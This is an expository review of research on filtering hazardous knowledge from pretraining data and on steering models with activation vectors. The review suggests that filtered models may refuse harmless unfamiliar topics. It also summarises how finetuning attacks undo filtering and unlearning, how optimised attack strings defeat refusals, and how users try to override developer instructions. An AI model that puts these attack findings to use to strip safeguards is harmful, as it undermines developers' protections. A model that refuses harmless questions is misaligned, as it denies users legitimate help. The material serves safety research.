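Researchers have since checked some newer filters, but only for what they remove. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of web pages from 2024 and counted the named people the filters removed. The five filters aimed at harmful text generally removed women at higher rates than men. For example, the classifier used for the Dolma corpus removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since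 "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. The other two filters, which select for general quality, removed men at higher rates but left most of the harmful sentences in.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers rarely check for this kind of bias. Dolma's developers did, testing their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Chen and colleagues report no such test for Anthropic's weapons filter, and the main evaluations in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* cover knowledge, general ability and behaviour. The toxicity results don't apply directly to a biology filter, but a filter that uses a list of disease terms could plausibly remove text about the communities an epidemic hit hardest.

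### Filtering by AI companies

O'Brien and colleagues list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. The statements they cite all date from 2025, so they don't establish what the companies do for models released in 2026. None of the statements explains precisely what the developer removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Chen and colleagues describe the methods of Anthropic's experiment in more detail, but they don't say whether the company uses the filter for its released models.

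OpenAI made one of the clearer statements about filtering in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model. It wrote that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily afford such filtering but are too secretive for outsiders to know whether they do it.

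The paper's first author, Kyle O'Brien, worries instead that companies may trust filtering too much. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* argues that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop being enough as models improve, because attackers can still finetune a model or put the missing information in its prompt. Open-weight models would need to be unable to reason about the hazardous subject even when given text about it, and O'Brien thinks this requires new science because scaling up known techniques won't achieve it.

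## Removing labelled tokens

Many pages, like the laboratory history in the earlier example, mix a little unwanted text with useful text. When Rathi and Radford ran a token classifier over FineWeb-Edu, about 23% of documents had no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The other 40% or so had a small amount of medical text. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. They therefore tried removing individual medical tokens, to see whether a model could learn biology without learning medicine.

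The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their definition of medicine mostly follows the medical exams they used as tests. It includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology and virology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and health policy. Filtering could therefore remove the description of symptoms from an article about an epidemic but leave the account of how the disease spread through a city.

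### From SAE features to token labels

Nobody had a large set of text with medical tokens already marked, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder. They used an existing SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The labelling had three steps:

1. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another decided whether the description was medical. After Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions fitted them poorly, 600 medical features remained.
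2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their average on it.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted as medical if at least one of the 600 features was active on it at all. They repeated this step until no more labels changed.

Rathi and Radford required two features because a single one is unreliable. Some descriptions are poor, and a broad feature such as "references to health and medical information" can also be active on biochemistry. The third step extends labels from keywords to the words around them. In "insert the catheter", only "catheter" might pass the two-feature test. If a medical feature is weakly active on "the", that word is labelled too, and the label can then spread from "the" to "insert". Labelling stops at the first word on which none of the features is active. Rathi and Radford chose these cut-offs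 mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

To save compute, they labelled the corpus with a classifier trained on 8.2 million SAE-labelled tokens, half of them medical. Using the SAE throughout would have meant running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus, and the largest model they planned to train had only 1.8 billion parameters.

This classifier combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards. In "the virus spread through the office network", the forward model has read only "the virus" when it reaches the ambiguous word "virus", but the backward model has already read "network". A simple classifier uses both models' activations at that token to estimate the probability that the token is medical. The final version, with 224 million parameters, reached the F1 of 0.894 mentioned earlier.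 ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, reached 0.812. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference partly to training on similar text, since half of the small models' training data came from medical papers.

They built the document classifier on the same network, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 0.941 on whole documents, so a poor classifier is unlikely to explain why document filtering did worse in the experiments that follow.

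### One sentence through both filters

Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", and the classifier labels "insert the catheter" as medical. Loss masking and removal treat the sentence as follows.

| Words | Loss masking | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse will | The model reads them and learns to predict them | The same |
| insert the catheter | The model reads them but doesn't learn to predict them | The model reads three "hidden" symbols and doesn't learn to predict them |
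| before lunch | The model learns to predict them from the full sentence | The model learns to predict them from a sentence with a gap |

With masking, the model uses "catheter" as context when it predicts "before". The gradient from that prediction can change how the network represents "catheter", so over many sentences the model may learn something about catheters without being trained to predict the word. With removal, the word reaches the network only where the classifier missed it, but the model trains on fewer complete sentences.

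### Token filtering against document filtering

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using more text for the larger ones. They measured how well each model predicted medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from the preprint site bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects.

For a fair comparison between token and document filtering, the study used a series of 521-million-parameter models trained with different classifier thresholds, so that the filters removed 3% to 50% of tokens. A stricter filter raises the loss on medicine, as intended, but also on biology. At any given medical loss, token filtering gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

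### The compute slowdown

The paper's best-known figure is a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medicine. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford plotted the ordinary models' medical loss against their training compute. For each filtered model, they then read off the compute at which an ordinary model would have the same loss:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

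$C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the compute an ordinary model needs to match it. (The paper's appendix inverts the fraction, but the reported slowdowns correspond to this version.) Roland and colleagues use the inverse of this fraction as their compute ratio, but they look for the matching loss within a single training run, while Rathi and Radford compare separate models of different sizes.

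At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of over 7,000. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Both slowdowns increased with model size, because additional compute improved medical predictions more slowly in the filtered models than in ordinary ones.

A large slowdown can correspond to a modest difference in loss. If ordinary models' loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$ and the largest one had a medical loss of 2.0, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss of $2.0 \times 30^{0.05}$, or about 2.4, and a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss of about 3.1. The second loss is much worse, but it is only about 30% higher than the first, for a slowdown more than 200 times as large.

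The factor of 7,000 is also probably no more precise than "thousands of times". Rathi and Radford describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in compute, while a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. The matching ordinary model would therefore be smaller than any in that range, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating the curve below the smallest model.

Filtering also has to start early. In tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made loss masking about ten times less effective. A developer who filtered only the last part of the corpus to save compute would lose most of the benefit.

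### Medical exams and free answers

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a somewhat unfair test of masking, because a masked model isn't trained to predict medical words. It could understand such a word and still give it a low probability. They therefore also finetuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 general multiple-choice examples, then tested them on questions.

On questions from the US medical licensing exam and Indian medical entrance exams, all the filtered models scored close to chance. Document filtering was enough to do this, so token filtering could not lower scores much further. The models with token filtering did score lower on the US exam and on the medical questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

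The paper is inconsistent about whether token filtering lowered biology scores. Its main text reports no noticeable loss on any subject meant to be preserved, but the caption to the same results says biology scores fell slightly. A slight loss is the more cautious reading, and the more plausible one because biology is so close to medicine. Scores on other sciences and on non-science subjects did not fall.

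The team then turned the same models into simple chat assistants and asked them health questions that people often type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, in fluent English and factually correct. An answer could count as correct without answering the question, as long as its claims were true.

Token filtering made answers about 3 times less coherent and relevant and 10 times less correct than the ordinary model's, taking the lower of the two figures the paper gives for each. The text gives 4 times and 10 times, while a caption gives 3 times and "up to 20×".

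The answers to one question, about how adults usually get botulism, give a better idea of what the models had lost:

- The ordinary model correctly blamed food contaminated with a particular bacterium.
- The model with document filtering also blamed food, but named the wrong bacteria and added a fungal toxin.
- The model with loss masking blamed "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".
- The model with token removal described botulism as the formation of a larger cell, then repeated the phrase "cell division" until it ran out of space.

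When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models described both as something that happens below a certain temperature, evidently confusing the illness with cold weather. Such answers would be useless to someone seeking expertise, but an ordinary user could mistake some of them for advice, so a developer would want the model to refuse medical questions instead. Rathi and Radford were able to train the token-removal model to do this.

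The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on general instructions unrelated to health, with at most a very slight decline. That comparison comes from a single training run.

### Resistance to finetuning

Someone who has a filtered model's parameters can finetune it on medical text. Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of PubMed papers it takes to bring a filtered model's medical loss back to the ordinary model's. For each model they chose the learning rate that reached that loss fastest, so the attack was reasonably strong.

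They compared filtering with an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU finetunes an ordinary trained model so that its activations on medical text move towards a random direction, while its activations on other text stay the same. This resembles the circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance*, and it was fragile in a similar way.

Before the attack, RMU looked far stronger than filtering, with a loss on medical text about three times that of the model with token removal. But its loss fell steeply within the first few steps of finetuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. (The 13 comes from the detailed results; the paper's introduction gives 10 for token filtering.) A high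 loss before an attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist one.

As models grew, undoing each method took a smaller fraction of the compute spent on pretraining. This fraction fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over it increased with model size.

### A second comparison with much smaller gaps

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, ran a closely related experiment on models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They also tested their own method, suppression. The model trains on what is left of a corpus after the most heavily medical documents are removed, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step to raise its loss on some of the removed documents.

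The table gives results for the largest models. The last three columns show how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to test questions, compared with an ordinary model. A good method has a high number in the medicine column and low numbers in the other two.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed to undo it | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
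| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Token removal | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Token removal was again harder to undo than RMU, but only about 1.5 times harder, compared with 13 times in the earlier study. One reason could be that Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through document filtering. But that doesn't explain why the studies also differ on how token removal compares with document filtering. Token removal took about twice as many tokens to undo as document filtering did, while Rathi and Radford's figures imply nearly nine times as many. Their model was larger, and the two teams chose different filter settings and training methods, so it isn't clear which result a developer should expect.

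The biology results are also less favourable to token removal. When both filters removed 20% of the tokens, token removal did about 2.4 times as much damage to medicine as document filtering, but also about 2.3 times as much to biology, so it didn't clearly separate the two subjects better on this test. This single pair of settings can't overturn the comparison at many thresholds, though, because a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine might have damaged biology even more than token removal did.

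The number of tokens needed is small in every row. Token removal took about 230,000 tokens to undo, roughly the length of a long book and about 0.001% of the number used in pretraining. But restoring a model's loss on medical papers is easier than restoring its medical knowledge. Finetuning on journal articles quickly teaches a model their style and stock phrases, which probably accounts for much of the early improvement in loss. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08% of the number of pretraining tokens, the model with token removal was still worse at medical questions than the one with document filtering. By then, it did about as well as the model with suppression, even though suppression had taken nine times as many tokens to undo when measured by loss.

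Suppression did more damage to medicine than token removal did and less to biology, so training a model against the removed text may be better than leaving it out. Glarou and Jaggi did not test the two methods together.

### What label errors cost

In their experiment with randomly flipped labels, Rathi and Radford started from their best classifier, which had an error rate of about 11%. If the classifier is right with probability $a = 0.89$ and they flip a fraction $r$ of its labels, the new error rate is

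$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

The second term covers correct labels that stay unchanged, and the third covers wrong labels that a flip corrects. Flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

They then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The slowdown fell sharply with the first few additional errors and more gradually after that. Improving an already good classifier therefore still increases the slowdown a lot, while a poor classifier may need a large improvement before the slowdown grows much.

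Random label flips probably do less harm to the filtering than a real classifier's mistakes would. Random flips let through a little text on every medical topic, but a classifier that doesn't recognise a rare topic could let through nearly all the text on it. When the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, that topic might be the most important one to remove.

An invented example shows how their remedy, a lower threshold, compensates for errors. A corpus has 1,000 tokens, 200 of them medical.

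| | Tokens removed | Precision | Recall | Medical tokens left | Other tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 190 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 30 of 200 | 780 of 800 |
| Lower threshold | 400 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 4 of 200 | 596 of 800 |

More than half of the tokens removed with the lower threshold are harmless, but filtering removes 87% of the medical text and only 24% of the other text. A large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, but has very little to learn medicine from. Rathi and Radford's larger models followed this pattern more closely. The approach suits a developer with more text than the model needs, but is less attractive when good text is already scarce.

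### Token labels from coarser ones

SAE features may not exist for a specialised or dangerous subject, particularly if the SAE comes from a small model. Rathi and Radford therefore tried training the token classifier on cruder labels. Claude labelled whole documents or sentences, and every token was given the label of its document or sentence, even words like "the" and "Tuesday". These classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and filtering with them still worked, though its effect increased less with model size than it did with SAE-based labels.

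This probably works because the errors cancel out. "Tuesday" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, so the classifier isn't consistently trained to label it medical, whereas "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

In a related test, they trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter network and used its labels to train the larger one. The larger token classifier did better than its teacher, but when they repeated the test with document classifiers, the larger one did worse. Token filtering may therefore be the better choice when good labels are hard to get, even though it seems to need more detailed ones. Routing is meant to tolerate missing labels through the absorption effect described earlier.

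### From medicine to dangerous knowledge

Medicine is easier to label than most dangerous knowledge would be, because it is a large subject with its own vocabulary, textbooks and exams. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) point out in *Mark, Don't Erase* that in a field with both harmful and beneficial uses, the hazardous knowledge shares its vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with the harmless expertise around it. A paper on how a virus enters a cell could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and labelling it token by token doesn't separate the two uses.

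The classifier also detects medical knowledge, but the developer is concerned with medical ability. Some text with no medical words may still make a model better at medicine. For example, practice in weighing uncertain evidence might help with diagnosis. Some medical text may contribute almost nothing. Rathi and Radford suggest estimating how much each piece of training data improves the unwanted ability and filtering on that estimate, but they did not try it.

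Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it is hard to predict how well it would work on much larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still help in that case, because a model that has to work out a dangerous procedure step by step, instead of recalling it, writes down much more reasoning that a monitoring system could catch.

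Labelling would also become harder. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 2 9B had far more medical knowledge than any of the models in the experiment, so their labels could be used to train a classifier to identify what to remove. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. The classifier that outperformed its weak teacher offers some hope, but that result was for medicine, and the teacher was itself trained on labels from much stronger models.

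## Keeping toxic text and steering the model afterwards

Developers filter medicine or weapons research out of training data to keep that knowledge out of a model. Toxic language is different because a model that can't recognise insults may be unable to avoid them. The main alternative to filtering is to leave toxic text in the training data and steer the trained model away from toxic language whenever it generates text.

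Some early evidence for this approach came from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), which studied toxicity filters. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), that study found that filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. A developer who considers only the pretrained model therefore has to choose between a more toxic model and a less capable one. Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off changes if the developer also plans to steer the model.

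### How activation steering works

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations, $\mathbf{h}$. Activation steering changes that list while the model is writing. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Run the model on some texts that contain the concept and some that don't, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Average the activations over each group and take the difference, $\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{without}}$.
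3. While the model writes, replace $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + a\mathbf{v}$.

The number $a$ sets the steering strength, and a negative $a$ pushes the model away from the concept. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can change $a$ between conversations or set it to zero. The method still needs concept labels, but only on a small sample of text, and the developer can choose the concept after training.

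In an invented example, a layer has just two activations. Later layers use the first as a measure of politeness and the second as a measure of how close the sentence is to its end. In ordinary text, both stay between 0 and 5. They average (4, 3) on polite text and (2, 2) on other text, so $\mathbf{v} = (2, 1)$. The polite texts happened to have shorter sentences, which is why the second number in $\mathbf{v}$ isn't zero. If the activations at some point in a reply are (1, 2), steering changes them as follows.

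| Strength $a$ | Steered activations | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | A blunt sentence |
| 1 | (3, 3) | A polite sentence, slightly short |
| 2 | (5, 4) | A very polite sentence that stops too early |
| 4 | (9, 6) | Values the model never met in training, so it may repeat itself or write nonsense |

A cleaner direction, such as $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0.2)$, would do less damage. A strength of $a = 2$ gives (5, 2.4), which makes the sentence just as polite but barely changes its length. Even then, a large enough $a$ would push the first activation far outside its normal range.

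### Why more toxic text might help

Li and colleagues suspected that filtering makes the direction for toxicity less clean. A network has to represent more concepts than it has activations, so some concepts share directions, and a rare concept may end up mixed with unrelated ones. They measure this mixing as the largest absolute cosine between a concept's direction and any other concept's direction. In the invented example, the cosine between the politeness direction and the sentence-ending direction is 0.45 for (2, 1) and 0.10 for (2, 0.2).

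To test the idea, they trained tiny networks with room for four independent directions on data that contained twelve patterns. When some of the patterns were rare, their directions overlapped heavily with others. Adding more examples of the rare patterns made them easier to separate, reducing their overlap to about the level of the common patterns. That level was still around 0.8, so no pattern had a direction to itself.

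They then trained real language models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, mixed with 4chan posts that made up as much as 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so the 4chan posts did not replace any clean text. General ability hardly changed, and the average score over eight benchmarks was 51% or 52% for every mix.

The internal representation of toxicity did change. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the 384 attention heads in each model, the parts that combine information from different tokens, to tell toxic text from harmless text. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none. But the model trained on 4chan text also had more heads on which the probe did especially well, which matters because the team's steering method changes only the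 30 most accurate heads.

### Toxicity after steering

The team gave each model 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100 with Perspective, an automatic scoring tool, and measured damage to general ability by the loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text.

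| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

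Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering applied to both, it was much less toxic than the clean model, and its loss barely rose. Strong steering almost eliminated toxic text on ToxiGen but seriously damaged the model's predictions. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it typically gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it gave before.

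The advantage is less clear at higher strengths. The same steering setting raises the 4chan model's loss more, so it is fairer to compare settings with a similar loss, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (a loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). The 4chan model was then far less toxic on ToxiGen, 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, 14.3 against 13.3. Li and colleagues' claim of a better trade-off therefore holds well for weak steering, but on only one of the two tests for stronger steering.

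Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues picked the 10% model because it did best in these tests, so its scores are probably a little better than it would get on new ones. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

Toxic training text also helped some other methods. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which finetunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model had a ToxiGen score of 38.9 and the 4chan model had 27.5. After finetuning on example answers, the difference was much smaller, 39.3 against 37.6.

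Li and colleagues also compared steering with the toxicity instructions that Prabhumoye and colleagues put before training text. A model trained with those instructions scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts with a loss of 2.73, so the weakly steered 4chan model did better on all three measures. But if the labelled corpus was C4 alone, the comparison is unfair to labelling, because the model would have seen few toxic passages that could teach it what the label meant.

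In a further test on 200 harmful requests, optimised attack strings succeeded about 80% of the time against both models without steering. Strong steering lowered this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The effect of steering is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two steered models could be.

All these results come from small models and a single concept. Steering, like SafeBeam, protects a model only while its developer controls how it generates text. Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than one trained on clean text.

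### Refusals after token removal

Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter models they had trained with medical text filtered out. Using three random seeds, they finetuned the chat versions to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally, then tried them on new examples of both.

| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
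|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens removed | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens masked in the loss | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more frequent than for ordinary requests | Frequent |

So the benefit came from removing tokens, and masking them gave no improvement over ordinary training. The model trained with document filtering had largely failed to learn which requests to refuse. Results were similar when the team trained the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence.

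These results seem to contradict the finding that models need toxic text in their training data to handle it well. Rathi and Radford reply that the two tasks differ. A model trained on almost no medical words can learn to refuse by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to detect this way because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. A model trained on only harmless uses of those words has to infer their meaning from context.

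This account could also explain why document filtering did worse. The filter kept some documents that contained medical words, such as a local history article that mentions a hospital, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar was less clear. Rathi and Radford did not test this explanation directly.

They did test one consequence of their account. If a filtered model recognises medicine mainly by its unfamiliarity, it should be poor at telling one medical subject from another. They trained linear probes to distinguish tokens in neurology papers from those in infectious-disease papers. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one at separating medical from non-medical text, at least at the larger sizes, but worse at separating the two medical subjects. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it harder to make it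 refuse questions about infections while responding differently to questions about the brain.

A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about an obscure hobby or a recent invention, which would be a second limit. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because its ordinary requests covered subjects the models had seen in training.

The sensible choice probably depends on the concept. Removing tokens makes sense when the model should know nothing about a subject and that subject has its own vocabulary. If the model has to recognise a tone or attitude, it makes more sense to keep the text, provided the developer can steer the model reliably.

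### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how reliable steering is. It tests two layers in each of two Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The 500 concepts for each layer come from descriptions of SAE features and can be as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, most methods that need training use 72 responses that express it and 72 that do not.

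The task is to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into the answer. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2: $s_c$ for how well it expresses the concept, $s_i$ for how well it relates to the instruction, and $s_f$ for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f},$$

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet and the model writes a fluent essay about the bridge. The scores might be 2, 0 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0. An answer that helps with the spreadsheet and mentions the bridge in passing might get 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

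Because the right strength varies, Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

| Method | How it controls the model | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes an instruction about the concept | 0.894 |
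| LoReFT | Finetunes a small module that edits activations | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | Changes all the parameters | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Finetunes a small set of added parameters | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a steering vector to detect the concept and to write about it | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the vector $\mathbf{v}$ described above | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of one SAE feature | 0.165 |
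| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a classifier uses | 0.098 |

Prompting did best, and its lead grew on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and the difference in means stayed at about 0.24. As in the two-dimensional example, raising the steering strength always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, raising it beyond a certain point also weakened the concept.

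A direction that detects a concept well can be almost useless for steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues measured detection as the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it. The difference in means (0.942) and the linear probe (0.940) scored highest, but both steered poorly. This result fits Madsen and colleagues' earlier point that a model may not use a concept that others can read from its activations. It is also a reason for caution about Li and colleagues' probes, although their steering tests also showed an improvement.

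The poor score of SAEs may be due as much to their labels as to their features. Wu, Arora and colleagues note that automatic descriptions often focus on individual words and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to select and describe the features, and found that SAEs then scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

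### Better steering vectors

Much of the same team then found a better way to train the vectors. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS). It uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and trains the vector for two tasks at once. When the program adds the vector, the model should prefer the response with the concept. When the program removes the vector's direction from the activations, the model should prefer the ordinary response. For a steering vector $\mathbf{w}$, the removal is

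$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w})}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

This subtracts the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{w}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. With $\mathbf{w} = (2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{h} = (3, 3)$, the result is (−0.6, 1.2), which has no component along $\mathbf{w}$.

The next table compares a RePS vector with prompting. For the two smaller models, it shows the score from the better of the two layers. The larger models' scores come from a different set of 100 concepts and allow longer answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the smaller models' scores.

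| Model | Prompting | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 1.49 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 1.55 | 1.27 |

RePS matched prompting on the smallest model and reached a little over 80% of prompting's score on the larger, more useful ones. A single vector can therefore steer a model far better than the first AxBench results suggested.

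Keeping insults out of an answer means suppressing a concept, so tests of suppression are more relevant to toxicity than tests of adding a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppression by applying the vectors in reverse to prompts that called for the unwanted concept, and replaced the concept score $s_c$ with $2 - s_c$. Prompting again did better. On the 27-billion-parameter model, it scored 1.26 and the RePS vector scored 1.03.

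The ranking changed when the user tried to override the control. The developer's instruction set one of 20 simple rules, and the user told the model to ignore it. Prompting scored 0.43 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.28 on the larger one, probably because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's. The RePS vectors scored 0.87 and 0.73. A user's prompt can't remove a change to the model's activations, so steering has an advantage when the user is hostile but has no access to the parameters.

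### Broad and narrow concepts

Steering vectors work much better for setting a general tone than for producing exact wording. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested this with SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the first level, express enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis at the second, and use the word "hooray" at the third.

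A language model scored the answers for concept, instruction and fluency, as in AxBench but from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic means for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, averaged over the three domains from the paper's detailed results. (For some of these averages the paper's text gives slightly lower figures.)

| Method | General aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
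| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For a general aim, even the simple difference in means matched prompting, but it failed almost completely on exact wording, where RePS kept some control. Two other models of similar size showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompting did so well on AxBench, since many SAE features are narrow.

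These results are fairly encouraging for steering against toxicity, which is a broad quality, but less so for a developer who wants to control one narrow topic among thousands. Xu and colleagues tested only one concept at a time in single replies, so it is unclear how well several vectors would work together or how well the steering would last through a long conversation.

### Attention-guided steering

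Steering sometimes appears to fail because activations were measured in the wrong place. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, studied 512 concepts, including fears, moods, areas of expertise and famous people. To find the direction for a fear of marriage, they asked the model to comment on statements, and for half of them they first told it to play someone with that fear. Earlier methods compared the activations from such prompts at one fixed token near the end of the prompt.

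The choice of token made an enormous difference. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one formatting token gave a success rate of 75% for fears and 73% for moods. Another gave 10% for fears and 99% for moods. No single token was best for everything, so Davarmanesh and colleagues made two changes:

- At each layer they used the token that paid the most attention to the instruction. (Attention is the weight that a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes the current one.) This raised the average success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%.
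- They replaced the yes-or-no label for each prompt with the amount of attention that the chosen token paid to the instruction. A request to play someone afraid of snakes affects an answer about fears more than one about the colour of the sky, so the two prompts shouldn't count equally. This raised the rate to 94.8%.

The second change shows that graded labels, which record how strongly a concept is present, can be more useful than labels that record only its presence. On Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, graded labels raised the success rate from 74.7% to 83.0%, but on Llama 3.1 of the same size they lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many training prompts, graded labels did better on both models, though only slightly on Llama 3.1.

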